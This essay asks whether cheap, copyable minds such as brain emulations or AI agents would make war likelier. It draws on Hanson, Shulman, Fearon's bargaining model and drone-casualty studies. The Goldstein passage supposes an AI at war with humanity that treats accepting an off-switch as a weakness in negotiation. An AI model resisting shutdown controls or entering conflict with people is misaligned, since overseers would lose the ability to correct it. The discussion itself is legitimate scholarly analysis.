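# Would copyable, cheap minds make war more or less likely?

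## What is a world of copied minds, and who could go to war in it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's mind on a computer. Technicians would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals the same way. A good enough model would respond to the world much as the scanned person would. Nobody has built one for a human being, but economists and futurists have written about the consequences for more than thirty years, mostly because a mind in this form is a file that can be copied. An army could train one soldier, run a million copies of her, and restart her from a backup if she died. It is unclear whether groups of such minds would fight more or less than human groups do. They might be more willing to go to war if they could replace their dead cheaply, but the machines and cities that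 the minds run on would still be expensive to lose.

The most detailed picture of such a world comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes cheap emulation and uses standard physics, economics and sociology to work out what would follow. "Em" is his short form of "emulation". In an interview that Horgan published as *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared making an em to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can write software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and the program then runs without anybody understanding how it works.

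An em differs from software that only imitates a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent something plausible. An em would recall the memory, or report that it had none, because it reproduces the causes of the person's behaviour as well as the behaviour. "Copied mind" is a broader term for any mind that runs as software and can be copied exactly, whether or not it began as a brain scan.

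Copying, storage and speed are the three properties of an em that matter most for war. Copying an em onto blank hardware creates a second em with the same memories and habits, and the two lead separate lives from then on. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a clan.

An archive copy is a saved state of a mind that can be used to start a new copy. Hanson expects ems to afford one at least every five minutes of subjective time, meaning time as the mind experiences it. A missile that destroys an em soldier therefore destroys a machine, perhaps a robot body, and a few minutes of memory, provided the archive survives and somebody pays for new hardware. But anyone who steals an archive can run the mind and torture it or put it to work, a danger human soldiers never face. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson suggests that ems would fear this theft more than the death of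 any single copy.

Speed depends on hardware. An em on faster machines thinks faster, and Hanson expects the cost to rise in proportion, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The same budget could therefore run one em at a thousand times human speed or a thousand ems at human speed. He puts the typical em near the thousandfold mark, where a calendar year holds about a thousand subjective years. (The robot body that would feel natural at that speed stands two millimetres tall.)

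### Hanson's scenario

In this scenario, training a worker is slow and expensive, but someone has to pay for it only once. Hanson gave Gizmodo the example of a good lawyer, who could then be copied a billion times.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not much care whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to fund a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on a lawyer's wage, even after repaying a loan for its own brain and body. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept. Even if most ems refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing lawyers could fill the market. In Hanson's 2016 book, wages settle within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs.

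The same competition determines who gets copied. Employers want the most productive minds, so most wages go to about a thousand clans. The ems crowd together because, at a thousand times human speed, two of them must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay. Meeting virtually also avoids the traffic that limits the size of our cities, so the ems form a few very dense city-states. The economy grows fast because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. Hanson estimates that it doubles every few weeks, based on how long today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass and on how growth has accelerated over human history.

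Hanson's argument assumes that emulation works and is cheap, that brains remain too poorly understood to redesign beyond small tweaks, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Wages fall only if some people are willing to make copies, lenders fund them, and there is no effective ban. He also assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which looks wrong in 2026. He chose some of his numbers because they seemed likely and others because they kept the analysis simple, so his round figure of a thousand clans deserves little weight.

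A 2016 review at Econlib accepted the technology as a premise but said the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson calls his own conclusions "often weak guesses". The wage argument seems the strongest part, since it needs so few participants. The prediction of a handful of giant cities is weaker, but it matters more for war because the number and size of the cities determine the number and size of the rivals. Hanson's variations on his scenario include smaller cities, laws against copying, fragmented clans and stronger global government, any of which would change who could go to war.

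### Who the parties could be

Clans could fight each other. Wars could also break out between cities or between states that each have members from many clans. Or copied minds could fight biological humans.

Hanson took up the last possibility in 1994 by asking why short people do not rise up one night and kill the tall. His answer was that they would struggle to coordinate, they would set a precedent that might be used against them next, and some of their best friends are tall. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he advised letting emulations live and work among humans. His later scenario does not fit that advice well, because humans live far from the emulations' cities, comfortably retired on their investments, and rely for protection on the institutions that emulations use to keep the peace among themselves.

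In a war of that sort, only one side could duplicate its fighters, and that side might also think a thousand times faster, so the outcome would mostly reflect unequal strength. To find out how copying affects the chance of war, it is more useful to compare wars in which both sides are copied minds, with archives and cheap replacements, to wars between human groups, who have neither.

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, and he treats clans as units of finance, legal liability and politics. In the politics he describes, clans form shifting coalitions inside firms and cities, so they are closer to parties in a parliament than to countries or tribes with armies. A clan need not own territory. If a thousand clans supply most of the workers in a few cities, the larger clans probably have members in all of them, and a war between two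 cities would put copies of the same person on both sides.

Members of a clan might not stand together either. Hanson expects most ems to give their personal loyalty to their job and their team, and teams usually combine different clans. In 1994 he thought that some families of copies might be very loyal while others "might fight constantly". The most loyal clans would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. If clans are less loyal than that, Hanson's point about separation suggests that cities are more likely than clans to go to war. Clans would then matter as factions within cities and as ties between them.

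### What would count as more war

Wars can become more frequent, longer or more destructive, and one of these can increase while another decreases. Morris (2012), in *Evolution of War*, notes that historians call the twentieth century's wars the bloodiest ever, with probably a hundred million dead, while social scientists describe war as less common today than at any time before. Both can be right. In 1994, Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in emulation beyond the risks of a sudden transition, but by 2016 he expected big cities to mean "fewer small wars, but more big wars".

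Because ems can think much faster than humans, the frequency and duration of their wars depend on whether we measure in calendar time or subjective time. A week of fighting lasts about 19 subjective years for an em running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson thinks the early em era might last only a year or two of calendar time. Suppose it lasted two years and included two wars. That would be one war per calendar year but only one per thousand subjective years, a far lower rate than any human civilisation has achieved. Subjective time is the better measure of how warlike ems are, since they quarrel, plan and negotiate at that speed. Calendar time matters more to humans living nearby and to anything that depends on how fast factories work.

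Destruction also needs a new measure, because the usual one among humans, the number of dead, doesn't separate ems that can be restored from archives from those that can't. If a battle destroys a million ems whose archives are safe, the losses are a million machines and a few minutes of each em's memory. A raid that erases every copy and archive of one clan kills fewer ems but ends a person permanently. A war's destruction is better measured by the share of hardware and infrastructure it ruins and the number of minds that nobody can restore.

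### Where things stand in 2026

Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, expects human brain emulation in the next few decades rather than the next few years, and gives his reasons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. No team has recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a full synaptic map of a human brain as far beyond technical and economic feasibility.

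Running a model of the right size is also hard. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed (far short of a thousand times faster than life), and the team had to guess much of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan.

In the most striking recent demonstration, in March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model cannot form memories. That is a basic gap for Hanson's scenario, because a mind that cannot learn cannot be the trained worker the scenario starts with.

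Mass copying has arrived without brain scans. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort used 10,000 agents over 88 hours. An agent here is a running session of an AI model that carries out a task, and many sessions can share one trained model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the hardware due by the end of 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Software developers therefore already train once and then copy, as in Hanson's scenario, but the copies lack the human psychology that his scenario assumes.

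Some arguments about war depend on minds being like ours. If ageing makes people calmer, or poverty makes them readier to fight, or a person feels for a copy what she would feel for a twin, then ems might behave the same way, but there is no particular reason to expect AI agents to. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar distinction. It says that emulations seem likely to inherit human motives, though these might not survive in such a strange environment, whereas it is unclear whether many other forms of advanced AI would have goals at all.

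Other arguments need only cheap copying and a decision-maker that weighs costs against aims. These include arguments about the cost of replacing a trained fighter, how fast an army can grow, and whether a group that makes everything for itself loses much when trade stops. Arguments about trust between copies only partly belong in this group. Two identical programs could predict each other well without any fellow feeling, but the family loyalty Hanson expects of clans depends at least partly on their members having once been human.

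## Why do groups fight at all, and how does the price of a life enter?

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so both would do better to agree at the start to whatever settlement eventually ends it. The standard statement of this puzzle comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that most accounts of war explain why a leader might find fighting attractive, but not why the two sides failed to find a deal they both preferred. His model requires only that each side weigh its losses against its aims, so it applies to copied minds as well as to human states.

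### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, the fighting causes losses of a to A and b to B. War is worth p − a to A on average, so A prefers any peaceful share larger than that. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between p − a and p + b to fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, is the value that the war would destroy.

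If the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and each would suffer war losses of 0.1, the range runs from 0.40 to 0.60. With war losses of only 0.01 each, it runs from 0.49 to 0.51.

The price of a life is one part of the costs a and b. Fearon measures these against the value of the prize, so they depend on the stakes as well as the damage. A state might expect a war to cost it 0.10 of the prize's value, with 0.06 for the dead and 0.04 for wrecked equipment and lost output. If it could replace its dead for almost nothing, the cost would fall to about 0.04. If the prize then doubled in value and the losses of equipment and output stayed the same, the cost would fall to about 0.02.

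As the losses expected from war shrink, more existing divisions of territory become worth challenging. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep what it has. Suppose A holds 45% of a territory worth 1, and A and B have equal chances of winning all of it in a war. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.40 to A, so A prefers to keep its 0.45. If each would lose only 0.01, war is worth 0.49 and A is dissatisfied. If existing divisions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share that leaves one side dissatisfied would rise from 80% to 98%. Real borders probably follow military strength more closely than an even spread would, so the true rise would be smaller.

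The range exists only under three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. There must be some true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Neither side must enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the sides must be able to divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or favours. If they can't divide it, they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell objects that the loser of a lottery may simply fight anyway, so the real difficulty is getting both sides to keep their word. Copying would make at least one kind of prize easier to share, since two cities that both want a brilliant engineer could each have a copy.

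### Why a narrow range is not yet a war

Suppose A knows B's cost exactly and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A asks for just under p + b, and B accepts because fighting would be slightly worse, so there is no war. With evenly matched sides, A gets about 0.60 when war would cost B 0.1 and about 0.51 when it would cost B 0.01.

Gartzke (1999) concludes in *War Is in the Error Term* that two sides can build anything they both know beforehand into a settlement. If everyone knows that soldiers are cheap to replace, the terms of peace change, but the peace can hold. Suppose B makes the offer instead. B must give A at least 0.40 if war would cost A 0.1, and at least 0.49 if it would cost A 0.01. A state that learned to copy its soldiers could therefore win better terms without using them.

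Something else has to go wrong before a dispute becomes a war. Often the problem is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve. They could avoid a mistake by telling each other the truth, but both gain by exaggerating. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

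A state can make a warning more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, that a bluffing state would not want to pay for. Cheap copying could weaken this signal, because adding a million soldiers for very little money wouldn't prove that a state is willing to fight.

Even when neither side is hiding anything, war can result from a commitment problem, in which one side can't trust the other to keep to a deal. In 1939 Finland refused to give up tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that Finnish leaders feared he would use the gain to press for more. Copied minds could fight over computing hardware for the same reason, since the side that holds more of it can run more soldiers. A commitment problem can also lead to preventive war, when a rival is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise to hold back later.

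Gartzke thinks such wars must be rare. If neither side can trust any deal, they have to fight until one of them can't go on, and the prospect of such a destructive war should deter both. Powell replies that private information explains long wars poorly, because the two sides learn about each other as they fight. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. He also points to Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. The two causes probably combine in many wars, as Fearon believes they did in 1914.

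The sides can also miscoordinate and fight even though a deal was available. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives the example of incompatible commitments. Suppose A and B each publicly commit to accepting no less than 0.55 of the prize. If the bargaining range is 0.40 to 0.60, either demand would be acceptable alone, but together they add up to 1.10. Fearon doubts that two states would fight merely because they failed to coordinate, since they can talk. But talking helps less when each side commits before learning what the other has committed to.

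### When one side has to guess the other's cost

The simplest version of the private-information problem shows how the cost of war can affect its likelihood. B knows what fighting would cost it. A knows only that the cost lies between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

Say A demands p + k, which is k more than its chance of winning. B fights if its cost is below k, so the chance of war is k/C. A larger k gives A more if B accepts but makes B more likely to fight. A's average result is:

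(1 − k/C)(p + k) + (k/C)(p − a)

This is highest when k = (C − a)/2. Dividing that by C gives the chance of war:

1/2 − a/(2C)

The formula holds when a is below C. If a is C or higher, A plays safe by demanding only p, and B accepts. This result is a special case of one that Fearon proves in his appendix.

The table applies the formula to evenly matched sides. The last column shows the value that war destroys on both sides, averaged over all disputes, including those that end peacefully.

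| Case | A's cost | B's cost | A's demand | Chance of war | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War is expensive for both | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.031 |
| Ten times cheaper for both | 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.505 | 25% | 0.003 |
| Ten times cheaper for A only | 0.01 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.595 | 47.5% | 0.027 |
| Ten times cheaper for B only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |

Dividing every cost by ten leaves the chance of war at 25%. A has a tenth as much to gain by pushing B and a tenth as much to lose if B fights, so A accepts the same risk of war as before. This would also hold for other spreads of B's cost, provided A's best demand stays below the whole prize.

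When only A, the side making demands, has less to lose from war, it can still demand a lot from a B that dreads war, and it risks much less by trying. In this model, the chance of war rises to 47.5%, higher than when both sides have less to lose. If only B has less to lose, A has little to gain by pushing and stops doing it. The dangerous period might therefore come when one city has learned to copy soldiers and its neighbour has not.

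More wars don't necessarily mean more destruction. When only A becomes cheap, wars nearly double in frequency, but the average loss falls slightly because A loses little in each war. B's average loss, however, rises from 0.006 to 0.023.

Gartzke uses a similar set-up but gets a higher chance of war, 50%, because he argues that A should demand what an average opponent would just accept. If B's possible costs are evenly spread, that is A's best demand only when fighting costs A nothing. In his example the prize is $100 and war costs A $20. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything up to $50, A's best demand carries a 30% chance of war.

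The unchanged 25% also depends on A's uncertainty shrinking along with the costs. Replaceable soldiers might instead remove a part of the cost that both sides already knew, leaving A just as unsure about the rest. Suppose war would cost A 0.10 and B somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15. A does best to demand 0.55, which B would accept even if its cost were only 0.05, so there is no war. Now suppose both sides' costs fall by 0.05 because neither counts dead soldiers as a loss any more. A's cost is then 0.05, B's is between 0 and 0.10, and the chance of war is 25%. If only one side's cost had fallen by 0.05, the chance would have stayed at zero.

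So the lesson about reducing one side's losses in war holds when those losses shrink in proportion, but it can reverse when copying removes a fixed, known part of them. Replaceable soldiers seem closer to the second case, since they reduce the loss from each death without making an enemy's other losses any easier to guess.

### Judging the strength of software minds

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 60% and B puts its own at 55%. If each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the disputed prize by fighting, A wants at least 50% of the prize and B wants at least 45%, so they can still agree. If each would lose only 1%, A wants at least 59% and B wants at least 54%, which together exceed 100%.

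In general, a deal exists only if the two estimates add up to less than 1 + a + b. Costs of 0.1 each leave room for 20 percentage points of combined overconfidence, while costs of 0.01 each leave room for only 2. Cheaper soldiers on both sides are dangerous here because they shrink this margin without making generals any better at judging the odds.

Fearon illustrates the problem with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to bargain. The Russians would not have believed Japan's claims of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

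Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. Goldstein argues that both sides would find it unusually hard to estimate the chance of victory. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and the fighting might be over information and networks, where there are few past battles to learn from. Tests of AI ability often measure the share of questions a system answers correctly, and nobody knows how to turn that into odds of winning a war. Biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to a machine. The systems' reasoning is also opaque, they can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings, and they may decide in nanoseconds.

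Two sides could still reach a deal if they were uncertain in the same way. Goldstein expects their estimates to differ, because AI systems and humans may analyse the same data differently and many humans may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Bluffing would also work better with so little solid information to check it against.

Much of this argument depends on the two sides being different. Two cities of ems would have the same human type of mind, similar hardware and access to the same speeds, so they should read evidence in similar ways. But they would have no record of earlier em wars, and they could hide their soldiers more easily than human armies can, since an archive is much easier to conceal than barracks. Inspecting each other's copies might help, if they could arrange it safely.

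Goldstein also worries about concessions that change the balance of power. An AI that let humans install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who let the AI improve itself. The same problem would arise between em cities if one asked the other to limit its hardware or hand over its archives.

Once a war has begun, keeping it small requires limits that both sides recognise without negotiating them. Goldstein takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who gave coastlines and the ban on nuclear weapons as examples. Humans and AI may share few such limits, because an AI might have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for it sparing ours. Two em cities would have many features in common, but outsiders would find it hard to tell soldiers from civilians, since a computer running a lawyer could switch to running a soldier.

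Goldstein argues from the general causes of war, without data on conflicts between different kinds of minds. The argument gives good reasons to expect bad estimates in a first war between humans and AI, but weaker reasons to expect them between copied minds that have long lived alongside each other.

### What the model leaves out

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars, but leaders often don't bear those losses themselves. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) compare a leader's risks and rewards from war with those of the whole country. If the two match and both sides can enforce a treaty, some payment from one country to the other will prevent war, but no payment will be enough if a leader's bias toward war is too strong.

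McGuirk, Hilger and Miller tested the idea that leaders go to war too often when they gain the benefits but don't suffer the losses. The economist Christopher Blattman described such evidence in an interview with Thought Economics, saying that members of the US Congress with sons aged 18 to 24 tended to oppose conscription, while those with daughters or no children were more willing to vote for war.

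A ruler who doesn't care how many soldiers die already acts as if soldiers were free. This ruler is like A in the third row of the table, who pushes hard because A loses little if a demand fails. Being able to copy soldiers would probably change this ruler's decisions less than those of a government that answers to the soldiers' families. How willing an em city is to go to war may therefore depend on whether its leaders would lose copies, hardware or position if the war went badly.

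The model also assumes that nobody wants the fight itself. A spiteful group counts its enemy's losses as a gain, which offsets some of its own losses. Clifton notes that such spite narrows the bargaining range and makes the other causes of war worse. A desire for honour or glory can have the same effect. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* describes Vladimir Putin as willing to accept the losses from the war in Ukraine in pursuit of glory and ideology.

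Ideas of fairness also affect whether groups fight. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) argues that hostile talk from foreign leaders makes a compromise look forced on the country, which gives its own leaders a political reason to fight. Leaders can then be afraid to sign a settlement even if it lies well inside the bargaining range. Ems would probably also resent compromises that seemed forced on them, and copying an em could spread its grudges as easily as its skills.

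Finally, leaders make mistakes that hidden information doesn't explain. If they reasoned as the model assumes, a rival's refusal to back down would sometimes persuade them that it was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning for that reason. He suggested that limited reasoning might cause more disagreement about strength than secret information does. A war council made up of many copies of one excellent strategist would be at particular risk, because its members would tend to make the same mistakes.

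## Would groups of replaceable copies accept losses that human nations refuse?

A country sure of winning a war may still hold back because too many of its own people would die. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that some groups of emulations would lack this reason for restraint. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A first strike by either would completely destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

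If the inhabitants care mainly about their own survival, the threat of retaliation should deter them. Suppose a citizen values her present life at 1 and death at 0. If an attack leaves her with a 10% chance of surviving to enjoy victory, she should favour it only if life afterwards would be worth more than 10, which few conquests could offer.

A superorganism would weigh the same attack differently, because its members already accept deletion for the group's sake and the group could replace them with new copies once it had built more hardware. Shulman concludes that losing 90% of its members would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

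People work best when rested and focused, so an employer could routinely save an em in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. If every copy worked for one hour, a city's whole population would be deleted 24 times a day. Trainers could also put millions of copies through different kinds of schooling, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

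Ems who refused to live this way would produce less, and superorganisms could outbid them for hardware. A country that banned the practice might fall behind its rivals within weeks. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to become the majority unless some global authority prevents it. This is the strongest form of the argument that replaceable minds make war more likely, because competition for ordinary jobs would produce a population that does not fear retaliation, even if nobody set out to create fearless soldiers.

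The argument has three main premises: members do not mind deletion, enough archives survive the retaliation, and the group can rebuild its hardware from the spoils of war. The third premise is questionable because a strike that completely destroys a rival might leave little to take except land and raw materials. Recovery would also feel slow to the survivors. A population cut to a tenth must double more than three times to regain its old size. If it doubled every three weeks, recovery would take about ten weeks, or roughly 190 subjective years for ems running at a thousand times human speed.

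Archives would be easier to protect. Suppose a clan hides copies of its archive at several sites, and retaliation has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance of losing every copy is 35%, and with fifty it is about 0.5%. The protection would fail if a single spy or computer virus could reach every site. A rival would do better to threaten the archives than the inhabitants.

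### Is deleting a copy a death?

Hanson writes that erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, but that deleting a copy made a few hours ago "could usually be seen as a rather small ...". *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, quotes this claim and questions it, arguing that each copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity.

Philosophers disagree about whether deleting a copy kills someone. Shulman draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that survival matters because of psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. On that view, nearly everything that matters about a deleted em survives in a copy saved the night before. Hanson compared the loss to being too drunk to remember a party. On a narrower view, each running copy is a separate subject, and deleting her kills her however many similar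 people remain.

A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Shulman reports that more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, while slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. So even philosophers are far from agreeing that a person survives as a copy.

The survey question also describes an easier case than the one a soldier would face. The traveller who steps into the machine has a successor who remembers stepping in, but if an em saves an archive at night and dies fighting the next morning, no successor will remember that morning. When she saves the archive, she can look forward to being restored because the restored copy will continue from that moment. By morning the archive is more like a twin who stayed at home, so she could sincerely volunteer at night and want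 to run away the next day.

Shulman responds with the case of an em who plans to split into two copies and cares equally about both. Her wishes are most likely to come true if the copies care equally about each other, so she has a reason to train them to do so before they separate. This might work if training can overcome a human fear of death, but nobody has tested that on a mind with a backup.

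Some ems might accept deletion even if they believed it was death. Shulman writes that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments. But a soldier who regards each deletion as a death will still want a good reason for it, and a state of such soldiers would still count 90% losses as a terrible sacrifice. Shulman's comparison with everyday deletion fits best if the members believe that little is lost.

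A state could also delete copies that object. The reviewer for Reason points out that copies given only enough energy and computing time for their task would have little chance to rebel. The soldiers' dread would then restrain only rulers who had to answer to them.

### What competition would select for

Hanson expects evolution to favour ems who are untroubled by losing a copy. He imagines a venture that might pay very well but will probably fail, leaving the copy that attempts it without the money to keep running. Many people would refuse because they dislike the idea of that "death". Those who see it as losing an evening would accept and, on average, grow richer and make more copies.

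Suppose each venture costs 1 and has a 10% chance of returning 30. A clan that sends one copy into each of a hundred ventures should expect to lose about ninety copies, but it has about a 99% chance of making a profit. Its average gain is 200, which it would give up if its members refused these odds.

Hanson thinks investors would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with extreme and flexible values. An army could do the same, and would need only one talented volunteer who felt calm about her own deletion. Copies of her could supply it with soldiers who don't fear deletion, but the civilians in Shulman's example also have to accept a 90% chance of deletion, or have no say in it.

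Selection for copies that are calm about losing one copy need not make them calm about losing most of their clan. The hundred ventures succeed or fail separately, so the successes make up for the failures, but a war can hit every member at once. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolution should favour roughly risk-neutral values over the long term, which implies roughly logarithmic values over short independent periods. On this view, a clan that keeps reinvesting its wealth should care about proportional gains and losses, because one very bad period can wipe out the gains from several good ones.

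Suppose a war offers even odds of tripling a clan's wealth or cutting it to a tenth. The average result is 1.55 times the starting wealth, but a clan that won one such war and lost another would have only 30% of what it started with. Clans that took this gamble repeatedly would tend to shrink, even if their members hardly minded being deleted.

Shulman's example avoids this difficulty because the attacker is certain to win. If the outcome were uncertain, a clan could still fear defeat even if competition had produced soldiers who don't fear death.

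### Do people support more wars when fewer soldiers die?

Human armies cannot restore their dead, but some can fight with fewer of their own people at risk. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that publics have become less willing to accept military deaths as families have shrunk. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) discusses his argument as part of a long debate about casualty aversion, the tendency of support for a war to fall as soldiers die. If Luttwak is right, a clan of a million nearly identical copies might tolerate losses that a family with one son would not.

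Christopher Blattman doubts that family size has much effect on whether countries fight. In Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Blattman on War and Centralized Power (Ep. 149)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether countries with one child per family would be less willing to fight. Blattman replied that war is so painful that people with real influence over their leaders will usually oppose it, whether they have one child or two. He put more weight on how concentrated power is. But he also thought that the United States stayed in Afghanistan so long because it was losing only tens of lives a year and spending perhaps 1% of national income on the war.

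These positions are compatible. A small change in how families feel about each death may matter little as long as war remains terrible for everybody. Soldiers who could be restored after death would be a much bigger change, closer to the difference between a major war and the later years of the war in Afghanistan.

Evidence on casualty aversion is mixed. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped sharply with the early losses and more slowly with later ones. Other researchers doubt that deaths have such a direct effect. James Burk found that American support for the intervention in Lebanon rose after the bombing of the Marine barracks, and that support for the mission in Somalia had fallen before the battle that killed eighteen soldiers. Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found that people tolerate considerable losses if they expect to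 win.

Drones allow a more direct test, because they remove the risk to the attacker's pilots. Walsh and Schulzke gave 1,000 American adults a mock news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda camps in Yemen. Each person read that the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. The odds of giving the strongest support were 28% lower among those who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. Support for drones was not clearly higher than support for crewed aircraft. A second sample of 1,202 people recruited online gave similar results.

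Respondents expected more military deaths with ground troops, but their estimates of success and civilian deaths hardly varied with the type of attack. This suggests that fear of casualties explains the preference for drones. However, the stories about drones included a statement that no American personnel would be at risk.

Walsh and Schulzke also tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the consequences. Their respondents read about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half of them also read that alternatives to American intervention, such as airlifting in more Iraqi troops, would probably work. This made them 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to support the attack. The effect was about as large for drones as for ground troops, so respondents still cared whether force was necessary when no American pilot could die.

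Even the modest preference for drones may partly reflect what people infer from the choice of weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones when a mission would be especially dangerous for ground forces. In three experiments, they led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice, and support did not differ between drones and ground troops.

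European publics also seem to care less about the risk to soldiers than the theory predicts. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany using a version of the Yemen story. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. Telling respondents that no military personnel would be at risk raised support for drones only to 4.06, which was not a significant increase. The German sample showed no significant preference for drones. Reminding respondents that drone strikes have often killed civilians changed support much more, lowering it by over a point.

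If these results carry over to ems, making soldiers replaceable would increase public support for war only slightly, and concern for the other side's civilians might matter more. But the respondents were judging single strikes against terrorists, which many supported whatever the weapon. Replaceable soldiers could increase support more in a long war between equal powers, with thousands of deaths to avoid.

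Leaders may also respond more strongly than voters to weapons that don't risk their own troops' lives. According to Walsh and Schulzke, the United States had never carried out more than four drone strikes a year in Pakistan before 2008, but it carried out about 36 that year, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010, though it was not officially at war there. It had loosened its rules for choosing targets in 2008, so the pilots' safety does not explain the whole increase. Still, it is hard to imagine an American president sending ground troops across the border 122 times in a year.

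### What happens after a loss?

Cheap fighters could make leaders readier to use force and less angry when they lose fighters. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested the second possibility with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an uncrewed Predator drone, and the other three had lost a similar aircraft whose four crew members died.

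None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, and some joked about sending Katunia a bill. One team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams are too few for a reliable estimate of how often leaders would retaliate, and nobody played Katunia. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American military officers. On average, they chose a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

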